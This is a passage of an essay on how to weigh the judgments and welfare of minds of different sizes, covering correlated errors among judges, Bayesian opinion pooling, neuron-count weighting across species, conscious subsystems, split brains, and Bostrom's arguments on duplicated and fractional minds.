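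Small correlations matter a great deal when n is large. With a correlation of 0.01, the large mind's 1,000 judgments would provide only as much evidence as 91 independent ones. Winkler developed a model for combining information from dependent sources with normally distributed errors, and found that the result is "quite sensitive" to how dependent they are. We can't estimate r from ratings on a single question. A shared error moves all 1,000 ratings together, so they can be as tightly grouped as they would be if they were all close to the truth.

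Correlation also means that the right weight for a judge depends on who else is judging. This conflicts with a natural idea of consistency, that combining two separate groups should always give a weighted average of the groups' own results, with some weight on each. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021) prove in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* that, apart from some special cases, every method that meets this condition gives each member the same weight in every group.

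Suppose Ann, Ben and Cora are equally accurate judges. Ann and Ben were trained together, so their errors have a correlation of 0.9, while Cora judges independently. Ann rates A 0.7 above B, Ben rates it 0.1 above, and Cora rates it 0.6 below. Ann and Cora should get equal weight when only the two of them are combined, and their average slightly favors A, as does Ben's rating. But the best estimate from all three favors B. Ann and Ben together provide only as much evidence as 1.05 independent judges, so their average of 0.4 gets about the same weight as Cora's −0.6. Since Ben usually agrees with Ann, his much lower rating suggests that hers was too high. A method that satisfied the consistency condition would have to ignore this evidence.

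### Pooling opinions without weights

People's opinions contain information about how strong their evidence is, as long as we know what they believed before they saw it. Dietrich (2008), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, asks what a group should believe if every member gives a hypothesis a probability of 70%. The answer depends on the prior, the probability they gave it before receiving any private information. If the prior was 50%, each member has found evidence for the hypothesis, and the group should be more than 70% confident. If the prior was 90%, each has found evidence against it, and the group should be less than 70% confident.

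Dietrich's formula divides each person's current probability by their prior one, multiplies the group's prior by these ratios, and scales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. For two people who are both at 75%, the group's probability is 90% if the prior was 50%, 75% if it was 75%, and 50% if it was 90%. The formula has no weights, but people with strong evidence have more influence because they have moved further from the prior. Those who learned nothing have a ratio of 1 and no influence. Nobody has to describe their evidence, which may be too complicated to put into words.

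Most people don't combine evidence like this. Piccione and Rubinstein give a puzzle in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* in which 1% of newborns have a genetic trait. Of those who test positive on test A, 70% have the trait, and of those who test positive on test B, 20% do. If the tests are independent for babies with the trait and for those without it, a baby who tests positive on both has a 98.3% chance of having the trait. In surveys, many people gave answers such as 45%, the average of the two. Averaging lets the weaker test cancel some of the evidence from the stronger one, even though a positive result on either test makes the trait more likely.

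The prior is a serious problem for judgments of value. A person might be able to say how much visiting a farm changed their mind, but not what they thought of suffering before they had any experience of it. Dietrich raises a similar worry about priors in general, that people would not remember theirs even if everyone had started with the same one. One can assume that all options were equally likely to be right at the start, but the result then depends on how one divides them.

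Multiplying the ratios also requires the private information to be independent. Dietrich describes a jury in which the first juror has heard one witness, the second has heard another and the third has heard both. Multiplying their opinions would count each witness twice. To correct this, jurors who have heard the same witness also state what they would believe from the information they share, and the group divides out the duplicate. This quickly becomes unmanageable with many minds. In the worst case, every possible subgroup shares something, and the 401 minds in the running example would need more than 10¹²⁰ opinions.

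When everyone has the same information, there is no private evidence to add up, and Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, recommend geometric averaging, which multiplies probabilities raised to powers that add up to 1. If 400 people have studied the same report and are all 90% confident, the group stays at 90%, whereas if they had reached 90% from a lower prior using separate evidence, the group should go far above it. However, *Support for geometric pooling* shows that under certain assumptions geometric averaging can also give the Bayesian answer when people have private information. Dietrich and List justify ordinary weighted averages as a fair way to represent people's opinions, but not as a way to find the truth.

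### Predicting facts and choosing values

Predictions can be checked against events, so one might give people who predict facts well more influence over values. A result in Critch's *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) appears to support this idea. Two parties with different goals and beliefs are building a machine to act for both. They want its policy to be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, with each party judging by its own beliefs. Critch proves that the machine must then adjust the weights on their goals as it learns, multiplying each party's starting weight by the probability that party had assigned to the machine's observations.

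In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If they start with equal weights and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's, and the robot gives her the whole cake. If it looks green, Bob gets it. Beforehand, each expects a value of 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 they would get from half a cake. No robot that keeps the weights fixed can do as well for both.

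This is a bet, and Alice wins the cake because Bob agreed in advance to let her have it if he was wrong, not because her desire for cake turned out to be more correct. Critch also mentions an interpretation in which a hidden fact determines both how the world works and whose goals are right, so that good predictions are evidence for good goals. Critch introduces this fact as a fiction for the proof, and many people would call it a confusion of "is" with "ought". Critch suggests that it might still explain why some people feel they can discover moral answers by observing the world.

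The result also depends on the parties being able to bargain and willing to accept the terms, but a hen can't agree to stake its welfare on the color of a cake.

Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, gives each person separate weights for their values and their beliefs, and neither weight changes as beliefs change. The group averages values arithmetically and beliefs geometrically. Dietrich illustrates this with two gentlemen considering a duel, each 85% sure that he would win. Each would gain 1 unit of utility by winning, but the first would lose 5 if he lost, while the second wouldn't mind losing. With equal weights, the group gives the duel an expected value of −0.74, compared with zero for staying home, so it rejects the duel although both men want it. Critch's condition doesn't allow this rejection, because it requires the group to accept any bargain that both parties like,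 even when they like it only because they disagree about the facts.

Dietrich's separation suits the case of the vet and the hens. But on the evidence reading, factual skill could matter indirectly, because many moral disagreements depend partly on facts, such as whether fish feel pain. That skill may be narrow, and a simple average of probabilities can't easily account for that. Dietrich and List point out that giving people different weights on different events can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. For example, one forecaster gives rain 60% and dry weather 40%, while another gives them 20% and 80%. A group that trusts the first forecaster about rain and the second about dry weather gets a total of 140%.

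### Scoring moral accuracy

All of these methods need information about the judges' errors. For factual questions, one can ask experts about things whose answers are already known, compare their errors and set the weights accordingly. For questions about value, there is no agreed list of correct answers. If the tester supplies the answers, the judges who agree with the tester will score highest, and the weights will reflect the tester's own moral views.

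One alternative is to test for consistency. A judge who rates the same case differently on Monday and Friday, or who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, must be making some errors. Repeated ratings can also help estimate how large the random errors are. But consistency tests can't detect a bias that stays the same, such as always giving animal suffering no weight.

It is possible to work out how accurate judges are from how often they agree, without knowing any of the right answers. Suppose three judges answer a long list of yes-or-no questions. The first and second agree 74% of the time, the first and third 66%, and the second and third 62%. If their errors are independent and each judge is equally accurate whether the right answer is yes or no, then for two judges with accuracies p and q, twice their agreement rate minus 1 equals (2p − 1)(2q − 1). The three agreement rates give three such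 equations, and one solution is that the judges are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time.

There is a second solution, in which the judges are right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. They would agree equally often whether they were mostly right or mostly wrong, so one has to assume that at least two of them do better than chance. Evolutionary debunking arguments challenge both this assumption and the assumption that the judges' errors are independent. If two judges share a prejudice, they will agree more often, and the method will count that extra agreement as evidence of accuracy.

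The other option is to test people on different questions that do have answers, much as Sinhababu tests introspection on the loudness of sounds. The closer the questions are to value, the more relevant the test seems. One could ask people to predict how satisfied patients will be a year after losing a leg, or which of two jobs a friend will later regret taking, and check whether their 70% predictions come true 70% of the time. People who do well know a lot about how others will feel. Whether they also know what is good for others depends on how closely a person's good is tied to their feelings. Anyone who thinks the two are only loosely connected has little reason to accept the scores as evidence of that knowledge.

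## Counting judgments inside a brain

The calculations so far have assumed that the large mind makes 1,000 judgments and each small mind makes one. With a real brain, someone has to decide what to count. Considered verdicts don't help us compare a pig with a bee, so people who want to give larger brains more weight have looked for smaller units. The main candidates are the signals of neurons, groups of neurons that might suffer on their own, and the extent of a feeling.

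### Neural votes

Tomasik describes a decision as an election inside the brain. Some neurons push toward one action, such as going to sleep, and others toward another, such as staying up to reply to a comment. The side with more support wins. If sleep gets 45% of the votes and replying gets 55%, the preference for staying up is weak because it leads by only 10 points. Pulling a hand out of scalding water wins by a much larger margin, so that preference is stronger.

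The number of neurons voting also matters. Tomasik thinks the scalding water is so important partly because a great many neurons are sending strong votes. With invented numbers, a 10-point lead among a million neurons gives 100,000 net votes, while a 90-point lead among 10,000 neurons gives 9,000. A large animal's mild preference would then count about eleven times as much as a small animal's desperate one.

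Tomasik says it shouldn't matter much whether we count every vote or only the final result, since 55 votes for and 45 against come to a net 10 for either way. That is true if a brain adds up its votes, but it might average them instead. In the Reducing Suffering essay, Tomasik sketches two brains in code, a simple one with one temperature reading and a complex one with three. The complex brain's readings are 8, 11 and 7 degrees above a threshold, and it combines them into a weighted average of about 9. Someone who counts each reading as a vote gets a total of 26, while someone who counts only the combined reading gets about 9. A fourth sensor would raise the total but barely change the average. If the extra sensors only measure the burn more accurately, they don't make it any worse.

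It is also hard to say which neurons count as voters. Many signals in a brain register an edge or a temperature without rating it as good or bad. Even if we knew which neurons to count, the result could conflict with what the whole animal does. Tomasik imagines an artificial mind in which the sign of the emotional center's message is reversed before it reaches the motivational center, so the mind seeks out what makes it suffer. He calls this a "rigged election". Anyone who cares mainly about what the voters felt would want the suffering to stop.

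With people, Tomasik is more cautious. Suppose a person's neurons would on the whole accept a kick in the knee for a trip to an amusement park, but the person refuses. Tomasik feels intuitively that nobody should force the trade on them. An outsider's reading of the neurons could easily be less accurate than the person's own account, and leaders who could overrule people this way might abuse that power. He calls the danger "neural authoritarianism".

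### Neuron counts as a substitute

No one can hold these elections, so a common substitute is to count all of an animal's neurons. Humans have about 86 billion and chickens about 220 million, so a unit of human welfare would count about 390 times as much as a unit of chicken welfare. Rethink Priorities, a research organization that has studied how to compare welfare across species, examined three arguments for this weighting and found all of them weak.

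The first argument for giving more weight to animals with more neurons is that they are more intelligent and that intelligence adds moral weight. But the amount of information a brain can process also depends on how many connections its neurons have, how far apart they are, how fast signals travel and how soon a neuron can fire again. Some of these factors favor small brains. The link between intelligence and moral weight is also doubtful, since most people wouldn't dismiss a child's pain because the child scored badly on an intelligence test. Intelligence might even reduce suffering, because someone who understands that a pain will soon end may find it easier to bear.

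Another argument is that extra neurons produce more consciousness, or more intense pleasure and pain. One study found that people with a thicker cortex in a certain region were more sensitive to pain, but other studies have linked greater pain to less volume in brain areas associated with pain. Hundreds of brain-imaging experiments have not produced a reliable way to identify pain across all the relevant conditions. The pattern of activity and its connection to behavior seem to matter more than the number of active neurons.

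Abilities relevant to welfare require some minimum number of neurons. An animal in pain probably needs some representation of its body and a way to register how strong the pain is. But bees can recognize an object by touch after seeing it, or by sight after touching it, and they even play, which researchers once thought required a large brain. If such abilities matter, testing for them directly makes more sense than guessing from a neuron count. Rethink Priorities would keep neuron counts as one factor among several in an overall score.

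Counting only the neurons involved in pleasure and pain doesn't always shrink the gap between species. The Reducing Suffering essay notes that "hedonic hotspots", small brain regions involved in pleasure, take up about a cubic centimeter in humans and a cubic millimeter in rodents. That ratio of about 1,000 is roughly the same as the ratio of neurons in the whole brain. But the essay also quotes the biologists Chittka and Niven, who argue that large brains are large partly because big animals need bigger neurons, and partly because these brains repeat the same circuits many times to gain precision and detail.

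The imaging evidence is about how intense a feeling is. A larger brain could instead contain more feelings, or more extensive ones, at the same intensity, and both ideas have defenders.

### A brain made of a million insects

The Reducing Suffering essay describes a human brain of about 100 billion neurons as a million parts, each the size of an insect's brain. At any moment, some parts are signaling danger while others are suppressing the signals. Suppose that on average a tenth of the parts, or 100,000, are suffering. If someone then punches the person in the face, many parts carry on as before, but the number suffering rises to 200,000, an increase of 100,000. Since 100,000 is a million raised to the power 5/6, Tomasik suggests that the harm of an injury grows with the 5/6 power of the number of parts, and so more slowly than brain size.

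Lifetime suffering grows faster, in direct proportion to the number of parts. An insect that suffers a tenth of the time suffers for one minute in every ten. Over the same ten minutes, the human brain has 100,000 parts suffering at each moment, which adds up to a million minutes of suffering, or a million times the insect's total. On these assumptions, a human's weight relative to an insect's is higher when we are deciding whether to create them than when we are deciding which one to protect from an injury.

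The 5/6 power is uncertain because it comes from only two points: an insect, where an injury adds one sufferer, and a human, where it adds 100,000. Many other curves pass through both. For example, if an injury always affected an extra tenth of the parts in a large brain, the number of added sufferers would grow linearly, from 1,000 in a brain with 10,000 parts to 100,000 in one with a million. The 5/6 power implies about 2,150 added sufferers in the smaller brain, so the share of parts affected would fall from about 22% there to 10% in the larger one.

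Tomasik does give a reason to expect some decline. Large brains are more specialized, so when a rat hurts itself, many parts of its brain may keep passing along information as usual, while an insect's whole brain may be occupied with the injury. We can't infer from this how steep the decline is, and Tomasik describes the numbers as contrived. He also cares more about a real insect than about an equally large part of a human brain, since the insect is more autonomous and has more abilities of its own.

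### Could parts of a brain be conscious?

The picture of a million insects assumes that parts of a brain can suffer. Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, in *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, examine an argument that they can:

1. Some groups of neurons would be conscious if they operated in isolation.
2. A group that would be conscious in isolation is still conscious when it is part of a larger conscious system.

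Some groups of neurons would then have experiences that the person cannot access or report. A thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block offers some support for the second premise. In it, a billion people in China exchange radio signals in a way that reproduces the workings of a single mind. If the whole system were conscious, the people in it would surely still be conscious. Block meant the thought experiment as an objection to functionalism, the view that mental states depend on the roles they play in a larger system, because he found it absurd that the whole system could have a mind.

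Even a small probability that the argument is right can greatly change expected values. Suppose there is one conscious subsystem for every 220 million neurons, so that a human has about 400 and a chicken has one. If each premise has a 20% chance of being true, the expected number of conscious subjects in a human brain is (0.2 × 0.2 × 400) + (0.96 × 1), or about 17. If subsystems can be as small as 10,000 neurons, a human brain has room for 8.6 million of them. With a 5% chance for each premise and a 5% chance that such small subsystems are conscious, the expected number is 1,076.

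Almost all of that 1,076 comes from a 1 in 8,000 chance that there are millions of subjects. Raising the three probabilities from 5% to 20% increases the answer 64-fold, to 68,801. Few people could say confidently which of the two percentages is closer to their own view. With the 20% probabilities, a chicken has 177 expected subjects, so the ratio between the two species is still about 389, close to the ratio of their neuron counts.

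The calculation also requires the subsystems to feel bad when the person does. If a person has a headache and we can't tell whether it makes the hidden subjects better or worse off, their number gives us no extra reason to cure it. In the weighted sum, they would add to w without giving us any information about r.

Fischer and colleagues think the first premise is unlikely to be true. Its supporters often appeal to scientific theories of consciousness, some of which seem to apply to small networks. One of these theories links consciousness to recurrent processing, in which signals loop back to earlier stages. But many scientists present these theories as accounts of the brain activity that accompanies people's reports of experience. Finding that a certain kind of loop accompanies these reports in a whole human brain gives little reason to think that every system with a loop is conscious.

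Functionalism doesn't help much either. A human brain has more than 400,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's, but that doesn't mean it contains 400,000 groups that each work like a fly's brain. A fly's neurons evolved to run a whole fly, while each part of a human brain evolved to do part of a larger job. Some functions that may be necessary for feeling, such as selective attention, probably occur only a few times in each brain. The pain of rejection, for example, seems to depend on a high-level understanding of a social situation, which thousands of small groups of neurons are unlikely to have separately.

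The hypothesis might not favor humans in practice even if it were true. A theory on which 10,000-neuron subsystems are conscious will tend to imply that tiny animals are conscious too, and there are about 20 quadrillion ants. Fischer and colleagues advise against acting on the hypothesis for now. They add that someone could equally well invent a theory on which small brains have the most intense feelings because such brains lack the resources to dampen what they feel.

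### Split brains and octopuses

The best evidence that one brain can contain more than one subject comes from surgery. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibers that connects the two hemispheres. If researchers then show the patient different things on the left and right, the patient can describe only what was on the right and draw only what was on the left.

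*Counting subjects* (Gottlieb and Fischer, 2024) sets out the philosopher Elizabeth Schechter's argument that a split-brain patient is two subjects. People who have lost an entire hemisphere are still conscious. Each hemisphere of a split-brain patient, together with the rest of the body, is physically just like one of these people, so each can support conscious experience. The patient can't combine information from the two sides in speech or reasoning, which suggests that no one experiences both sides together. If one subject's experiences at a given moment are always experienced together, there must be two subjects.

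The weakest step is the inference from what the patient can report to what the patient experiences. A single subject might see both pictures at once but be unable to use them together. Each half could support a mind on its own, but this does not imply that the two halves support separate minds when both are present.

Blackmon (2016) argues in *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions* that if having a mind depends only on the intrinsic physical properties of things like brains, then a typical human brain contains many minds at once. Someone who thinks that a part's connections to the rest of the brain also matter can reject the assumption that only intrinsic properties count.

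Schechter's argument doesn't extend to octopuses, because an octopus arm is not a duplicate of anything we know to be conscious. Still, an octopus looks like an even better candidate for containing separate subjects, since about 350 million of its 500 million neurons are in its arms. An amputated arm will flinch from a pinprick, but the legs of people with complete spinal injuries also pull away from stimuli those people cannot feel. Gottlieb, in *Octopuses (Probably) Don't Have Nine Minds*, concludes that there is no good evidence of separate subjects in the arms.

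Gottlieb gives a probability of 2.5% that an octopus normally contains up to nine subjects who can fare well or badly, one for the central brain and one for each arm. This makes the expected number of subjects per octopus at most 1.2. For split-brain patients, Gottlieb puts the probability of more than one subject at up to 10%.

### The size of an experience

A brain with only one subject might still contain more feeling than another brain. Trammell (2024) argues in *Experience size* that experiences vary in size as well as intensity. When someone blind in one eye regains sight in it, their visual field expands, and what they see through the other eye doesn't shrink. The same could be true of the whole field of experience, which includes sounds and bodily sensations. An ache in both arms is worse than an equally intense ache in one, because there is more of it. If a human has a larger field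 than a fly, pain throughout the human's field could be worse than pain throughout the fly's, even if it was equally intense at every point.

Trammell thinks this undermines the common practice of comparing species by the kinds of feelings each can have and how intense they get. Fruit flies show what look like symptoms of depression, so such a comparison may put them surprisingly close to humans, and it would miss any difference in size.

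Trammell discussed the issue with Fischer, a coauthor of the subsystems study, and found that they disagreed most clearly about split brains. Both accept that a split-brain patient in an ice bath would be two subjects, each feeling one side of the body. Fischer thinks each can suffer about 0.99 times as much as the original person, so the bath is 1.98 times as bad as for someone with an intact brain. Trammell thinks each subject's experience is only about half as large as the original person's, so the bath is about 0.99 times as bad. Both estimates include a small reduction because some sophisticated kinds of discomfort may need both hemispheres.

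They also agree that, for an intact brain, intense discomfort over the whole body is about twice as bad as over half of it. This may seem to settle the matter in Trammell's favor, but it fits both views. Let −1 stand for the discomfort of one cold side, and leave out the small reductions:

| How discomfort combines | Intact brain, one side cold | Intact brain, both sides cold | Split brain, both sides cold |
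|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over the subject's field | −1 | −2 | −1 and −1, total −2 |
| Average over the subject's field | −0.5 | −1 | −1 and −1, total −2 |

On both views, an intact person is harmed twice as much when both sides are cold as when only one is. Cutting the brain in two then makes no difference on the summing view, but it doubles the harm on the averaging view because each new subject is cold all over. The views differ only when the size of the field changes, so no one can test them by asking people with intact brains how bad various baths feel.

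Trammell objects that, on Fischer's view, cutting a brain in half creates suffering from nothing. The cut makes the brain less integrated and brings it a step closer to being a useless heap of neurons, so it would be odd if it doubled how much the brain's feelings matter. A defender of Fischer's view can reply that the operation creates a second subject, and that adding another sufferer should make things worse. In the Reducing Suffering essay, Tomasik imagines a scientist who moves half of someone's brain into another body. He suspects that most people would give the two resulting people more concern than the original one. But this operation also creates a second body, with its own relationships and life to lead, which the ice bath does not.

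The practical difference is small if Gottlieb is right about the probabilities. With a 10% chance of two subjects, and an ordinary amount of suffering if there is only one, Fischer's expected figure is 1.1 and Trammell's is still about 1. The disagreement matters much more when comparing a human with a fly, since nobody doubts that they are separate animals.

One objection to Trammell is that the unpleasantness of pain may not be spread over a field. Pain has a sensory side, which lets you locate it in your left hand, and an unpleasant side, which may depend on brain structures that also respond to rejection or to other people's pain, feelings that need not have a location in the body. Fischer and colleagues similarly expect an experience to have only a few pleasant or unpleasant components, tied to its high-level features. A human's sharper or wider senses would then add detail without adding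 much pleasure or pain. Trammell replies that pain can clearly be bad in one hand and mild in the other, and that the size of the field matters as long as some unpleasantness works this way.

Another difficulty is that the theory might seem to imply that a deaf person's experiences matter less because they contain no sounds. Trammell doesn't accept this, because the brain can adapt to the loss of a sense by making other experiences richer. Trammell therefore limits the comparison to cases like a very recent amputation. This reply is reasonable, but it also shows how hard it is to infer the size of an experience from someone's senses or body, and nobody has a way to measure that size in a fly.

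### How fast weight grows with brain size

If a mind counts as a single agent whatever goes on inside it, its weight doesn't grow with brain size. Its weight grows linearly if small parts of the brain each contribute independently, as in the example of the cortical minicolumns. It would also grow at least linearly if many small brains could be joined into one large brain without losing anything valuable, because the large brain should then have at least their combined weight.

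The Reducing Suffering essay suggests something in between. A human has about 100,000 times as many neurons as a cockroach, but Tomasik feels that the human matters at most 100 times as much. Raising the number of neurons to the power 2/5 gives a ratio of 100. He chose the exponent to match his intuition, so it isn't evidence for the intuition, but it can be used to work out what the intuition implies for other animals.

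An argument for the square root starts with N identical brains connected to the same inputs and outputs. If each has the same experience as a single brain would, leaving aside whether exact copies count separately, total experience is N times as great. The signal to the muscles is also N times as great, so the animal overreacts to everything. Evolution could correct this by making each brain's experience weaker, by making the muscles respond less to it, or both. The factors by which the two are reduced must multiply to N. Total experience returns to that of one brain if only experience is reduced, and stays N times as great if only the muscle response is. Splitting the correction evenly reduces each by a factor of √N, which leaves total experience at N/√N = √N times that of one brain.

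For 1,000 brains, that is about 32 times the experience of one. But biology doesn't require an even split, and the answer changes if we divide the process into more steps. Suppose evolution could weaken the sensation, the unpleasantness that a given sensation causes, and the response to that unpleasantness. If each falls by a factor of the cube root of N, which is 10 here, unpleasantness in each brain falls by a factor of 100, and the total is only 10 times that of a single brain. An animal with 1,000 redundant brains might also use 999 of them for something else.

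Weight could also grow faster than the number of neurons if it came from connections between them. A network of n neurons has n² possible one-way connections, counting those from a neuron to itself, so doubling the neurons would quadruple the weight if every possible connection counted. Real brains have far fewer connections, about 7,000 per neuron on average in humans. If that average stayed the same in larger brains, doubling the neurons would only double the connections.

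Trammell favors faster growth for a different reason. If weight grows more slowly than brain size, then turning one human brain into several smaller animals' brains increases the total weight, but taking it apart completely leaves a pile of neurons with no weight. It seems strange that breaking up a brain should at first add value and then destroy it. Since a pile of neurons has no weight, weight per neuron must rise somewhere between that pile and the smallest brain that can feel. It could still fall after that, as it would if a bee's brain already had most of what matters.

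Under some ways of counting, the number of subjects in a brain grows exponentially with its size. Suppose a brain has 100 parts and would still be conscious after losing any 3 of them. It then contains 161,700 different groups of 97 parts that would each be conscious alone. A brain with 200 parts that could lose any 6 contains about 82 billion such groups. If every group counts as a subject, doubling the brain multiplies its weight by about half a million. But the groups share almost all their parts, so this counts the same feelings many times.

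### Insects and chickens

Fischer and colleagues cite a comparison by the researcher Carl Shulman that shows how much the results depend on the growth law. Shulman assumed that a typical insect has 100,000 neurons, a chicken 200 million and a cow 3 billion. He then calculated how many insects would equal one chicken or cow if weight depended on the number of neurons, its square root or its logarithm. The table adds some of the other laws. Its last column assumes, for illustration, that farming affects 200,000 wild insects for each chicken, and that each insect has a 20% chance of being able to suffer.

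| Weight grows with | Insects equal to one chicken | Insects equal to one cow | Value of the 200,000 insects, in chickens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (equal weights) | 1 | 1 | 40,000 |
| Logarithm of neurons | 1.7 | 1.9 | 24,000 |
| Neurons to the power 2/5 | 21 | 62 | 1,900 |
| Square root of neurons | 45 | 173 | 890 |
| Neurons to the power 5/6 | 560 | 5,400 | 71 |
| Neurons | 2,000 | 30,000 | 20 |
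| Neurons squared | 4 million | 900 million | 0.01 |

The insects outweigh the chicken under every law except the last, and in this example the chicken outweighs them only if the exponent is above about 1.4. The figure of 200,000 fits Shulman's estimate that there are probably hundreds of thousands of ants and termites for each farmed land animal. In a survey he cites, 7 of the 13 experts put the probability that insects can suffer between 20% and 50%. But farming doesn't affect every insect as much as it affects a caged hen, and it may improve some insects' lives or prevent bad lives, so we can't tell from the last column whether farming is good or bad for insects overall.

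Shulman's point was about consistency. People who proposed the square root or logarithm usually wanted to give cows and pigs somewhat more weight than chickens, and the square root does make a cow worth about four chickens. But unless farming affects far fewer wild insects than these numbers suggest, or affects each only slightly, their formulas also imply that its effects on those insects matter more than its effects on farmed animals, which most of them did not think.

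## Copies, repetition and duration

The argument for the square root does not cover whether exact copies of a brain count separately. The answer depends on what their judgments are for. Suppose a vet's mind runs on a computer, and a technician makes a perfect copy of it. The vet and the copy look at the same X-ray of a hen's leg, and both conclude that the leg is broken. If the vet has mistaken a scratch on the film for a fracture, so has the copy. A farmer who hears both opinions, or a thousand copies' opinions, has no more evidence than a farmer who hears one, because the errors are perfectly correlated. But if the vet had a migraine when the technician made the copy, there may now be two migraines, and relieving both may matter twice as much as relieving one.

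The copy becomes useful as evidence once it learns something new, for example by examining the hen while the vet studies the X-ray. Even then, both will repeat any mistake the vet picked up before being copied, such as a wrong idea of what a healthy joint looks like.

A single mind can also repeat a judgment. Someone who thinks "this farm should close" every morning for a year produces 365 pieces of evidence for closing it only if they reconsider the case each time. On the constitutive reading, it also isn't obvious that they have 365 times as much at stake, since they have had the same wish all along. By contrast, a toothache that returns every morning hurts again each time. The constitutive reading therefore needs a rule for distinguishing a new judgment from the continuation of an old one.

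### Two brains in the same state

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or one. Duplication is the view that there are two, and Unification is the view that there is one. Bostrom defends Duplication, mainly by pointing out what Unification implies. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, and torturing someone would cause no new pain if a brain in the same state already existed somewhere else.

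Such brains may well exist. Bostrom thinks the universe is quite likely infinite, in which case chance would produce every possible human brain state somewhere. On Unification, nobody could then cause any pain or pleasure, because every experience would exist whatever anyone did.

Unification would also undermine ordinary evidence. The radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of about 2.7 K. In an infinite universe some observers will measure 3.1 K, but far more will measure 2.7 K, which is why a reading of 2.7 K is good evidence of the true temperature. If identical experiences counted only once, the two readings would be equally common.

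The moral argument from infinity is less decisive than it looks, because infinity is a problem for Duplication too. If infinitely many pains of some kind already exist, one more leaves the total infinite. Under Duplication, though, our actions still affect which pains occur here. And the objection about copying a suffering brain doesn't depend on the size of the universe.

Bostrom could find only one explicit defender of Unification, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving identical inputs. A surgeon swaps one small part at a time until all the matter has changed places. He argues that if you were one of the brains, you would end up on the other side without crossing the table at any moment, so you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there were two streams of experience throughout, whether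 we describe the brains as having swapped places or swapped their matter.

### An insulator through the wires

If one brain has one experience and two identical brains have two, something must happen in between. To find out what, Bostrom assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and splits one in four steps:

1. Signals pass along the computer's copper wires as it runs the program.
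2. Someone imagines a plane running lengthwise down the middle of each wire. No current happens to cross it.
3. A thin sheet of insulation goes in where the plane was.
4. Someone cuts through the insulation and moves the two halves far apart.

Splitting the memory and logic gates in the same way produces two computers running the same program. Imagining a dividing plane can't create a second mind, and moving the two computers apart shouldn't either if they are already isolated from each other. So the second mind must appear when the insulation goes in.

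This is surprising because the insulation changes only what would have happened in other circumstances and doesn't stop any current that was actually flowing. Before it was added, current blocked in the upper half of a wire would have gone around through the lower half. Afterward, each half would respond to its own inputs, whatever the other half did. Bostrom concludes that the number of minds depends crucially on this counterfactual independence, the ability of two systems to behave differently even if they never do.

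The Reducing Suffering essay describes how someone could use the same case to argue for weighting by size. Inserting an insulator seems too small a change to double the total. If the total stays the same, each half must be worth half as much as the original, so a computer with wires twice as thick is worth twice as much. Tomasik leans toward Bostrom's answer, that the thickness of the wires matters little or not at all. In a 2012 note added to the forum thread on brain size, he points out that consciousness, unlike energy, is not subject to a conservation law, so splitting one mind into two could double the total.

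Doubling is easier to accept for Bostrom's computer than for a split-brain patient in an ice bath, because each half of the computer runs the whole program, while each of the patient's hemispheres handles roughly half the body.

### Almond's case for redundancy

Paul Almond considered a similar thought experiment and holds that thick wires do add value. According to the Reducing Suffering essay, he argues that more redundant hardware has more value, other things being equal.

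Almond defended this way of counting with an example in *taking occam seriously*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Suppose you know that you are a simulated person about to open a box. A billion computers are running identical simulations in which the ball in the box is red, and one computer is running a simulation in which it is blue. Almond thinks you should strongly expect red. Someone who counts programs instead of machines would say the chances are equal, since there are only two programs.

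Almond objects that counting programs makes the answer depend on trivial details. A switch might hold 11.964 volts in one machine and 11.985 volts in another, though both voltages represent the same digit. If that difference is enough to make two programs, the billion machines are running a billion programs after all. Another participant replied that identical minds have no location, so "Which computer am I on?" has no answer until the balls appear.

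The example supports counting separate machines, as Bostrom does, but giving extra weight to thick wires takes a further step. Suppose an engineer joins the billion machines, wire to wire, into one enormous machine. If you should still be just as confident of red, redundancy counts. Bostrom would then count only one mind, because the parts can no longer respond independently.

The two views also differ about ordinary brains. Large brains repeat many circuits, and on Almond's view that repetition would add value by itself. On Bostrom's view, a repeated circuit creates a second experience only if it is extensive enough, and isolated for long enough, that it would have been conscious alone. He considers a computer with two of every basic component, where each pair merges its output before passing it on. The duplication adds no experience, because a single logic gate is far too simple to support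 any.

### Fractions of a mind

An engineer could also stop halfway through the splitting, leaving insulation around only part of the computer. Bostrom thinks part of the experience may then exist twice. For example, if the separated parts are enough to support a headache but not the sight of the room, there could be two headaches and one view of the room. Tomasik suggests that a half-insulated computer might contain 1.5 minds, but on Bostrom's account each duplicated piece of the experience is copied in full.

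Bostrom does think true fractions are possible, for a different reason. He imagines a computer whose components are all somewhat unreliable. An "and" gate, which should output 1 only if both its inputs are 1, might work correctly 99% of the time. By luck, the computer completes a whole run without an error. If its parts are almost perfectly reliable, as in real computers, it has run the program. If they are pure noise, it has only produced a pattern that happens to look the same. It would be odd if the experience vanished at some exact level of reliability, so Bostrom suggests that the amount of experience declines smoothly as reliability falls, and that a run might contain, say, 0.85 minds.

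The pain in such a mind would feel just as intense, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two do. In the weighted sum, the mind's rating would stay the same and its weight would be 0.85, so a pain rated −10 would contribute −8.5. An 85% chance of a whole mind gives the same expected value, but the 0.85 weight here doesn't require any uncertainty.

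Bostrom also considers the view that it is indeterminate whether the unreliable computer has run the program. He replies that fractional numbers could then serve as a more precise version of our vague concept of a mind. The argument does not specify how reliable the parts must be to give 0.85 rather than 0.5, so the idea does not yet provide a usable weight.

A more basic objection also applies to the insulator. The lucky run and a reliable run go through the same steps and differ only in what might have happened. Anyone who thinks experience depends only on what actually happens will deny that insulation or reliability can change how much experience there is.

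### How long a preference lasts

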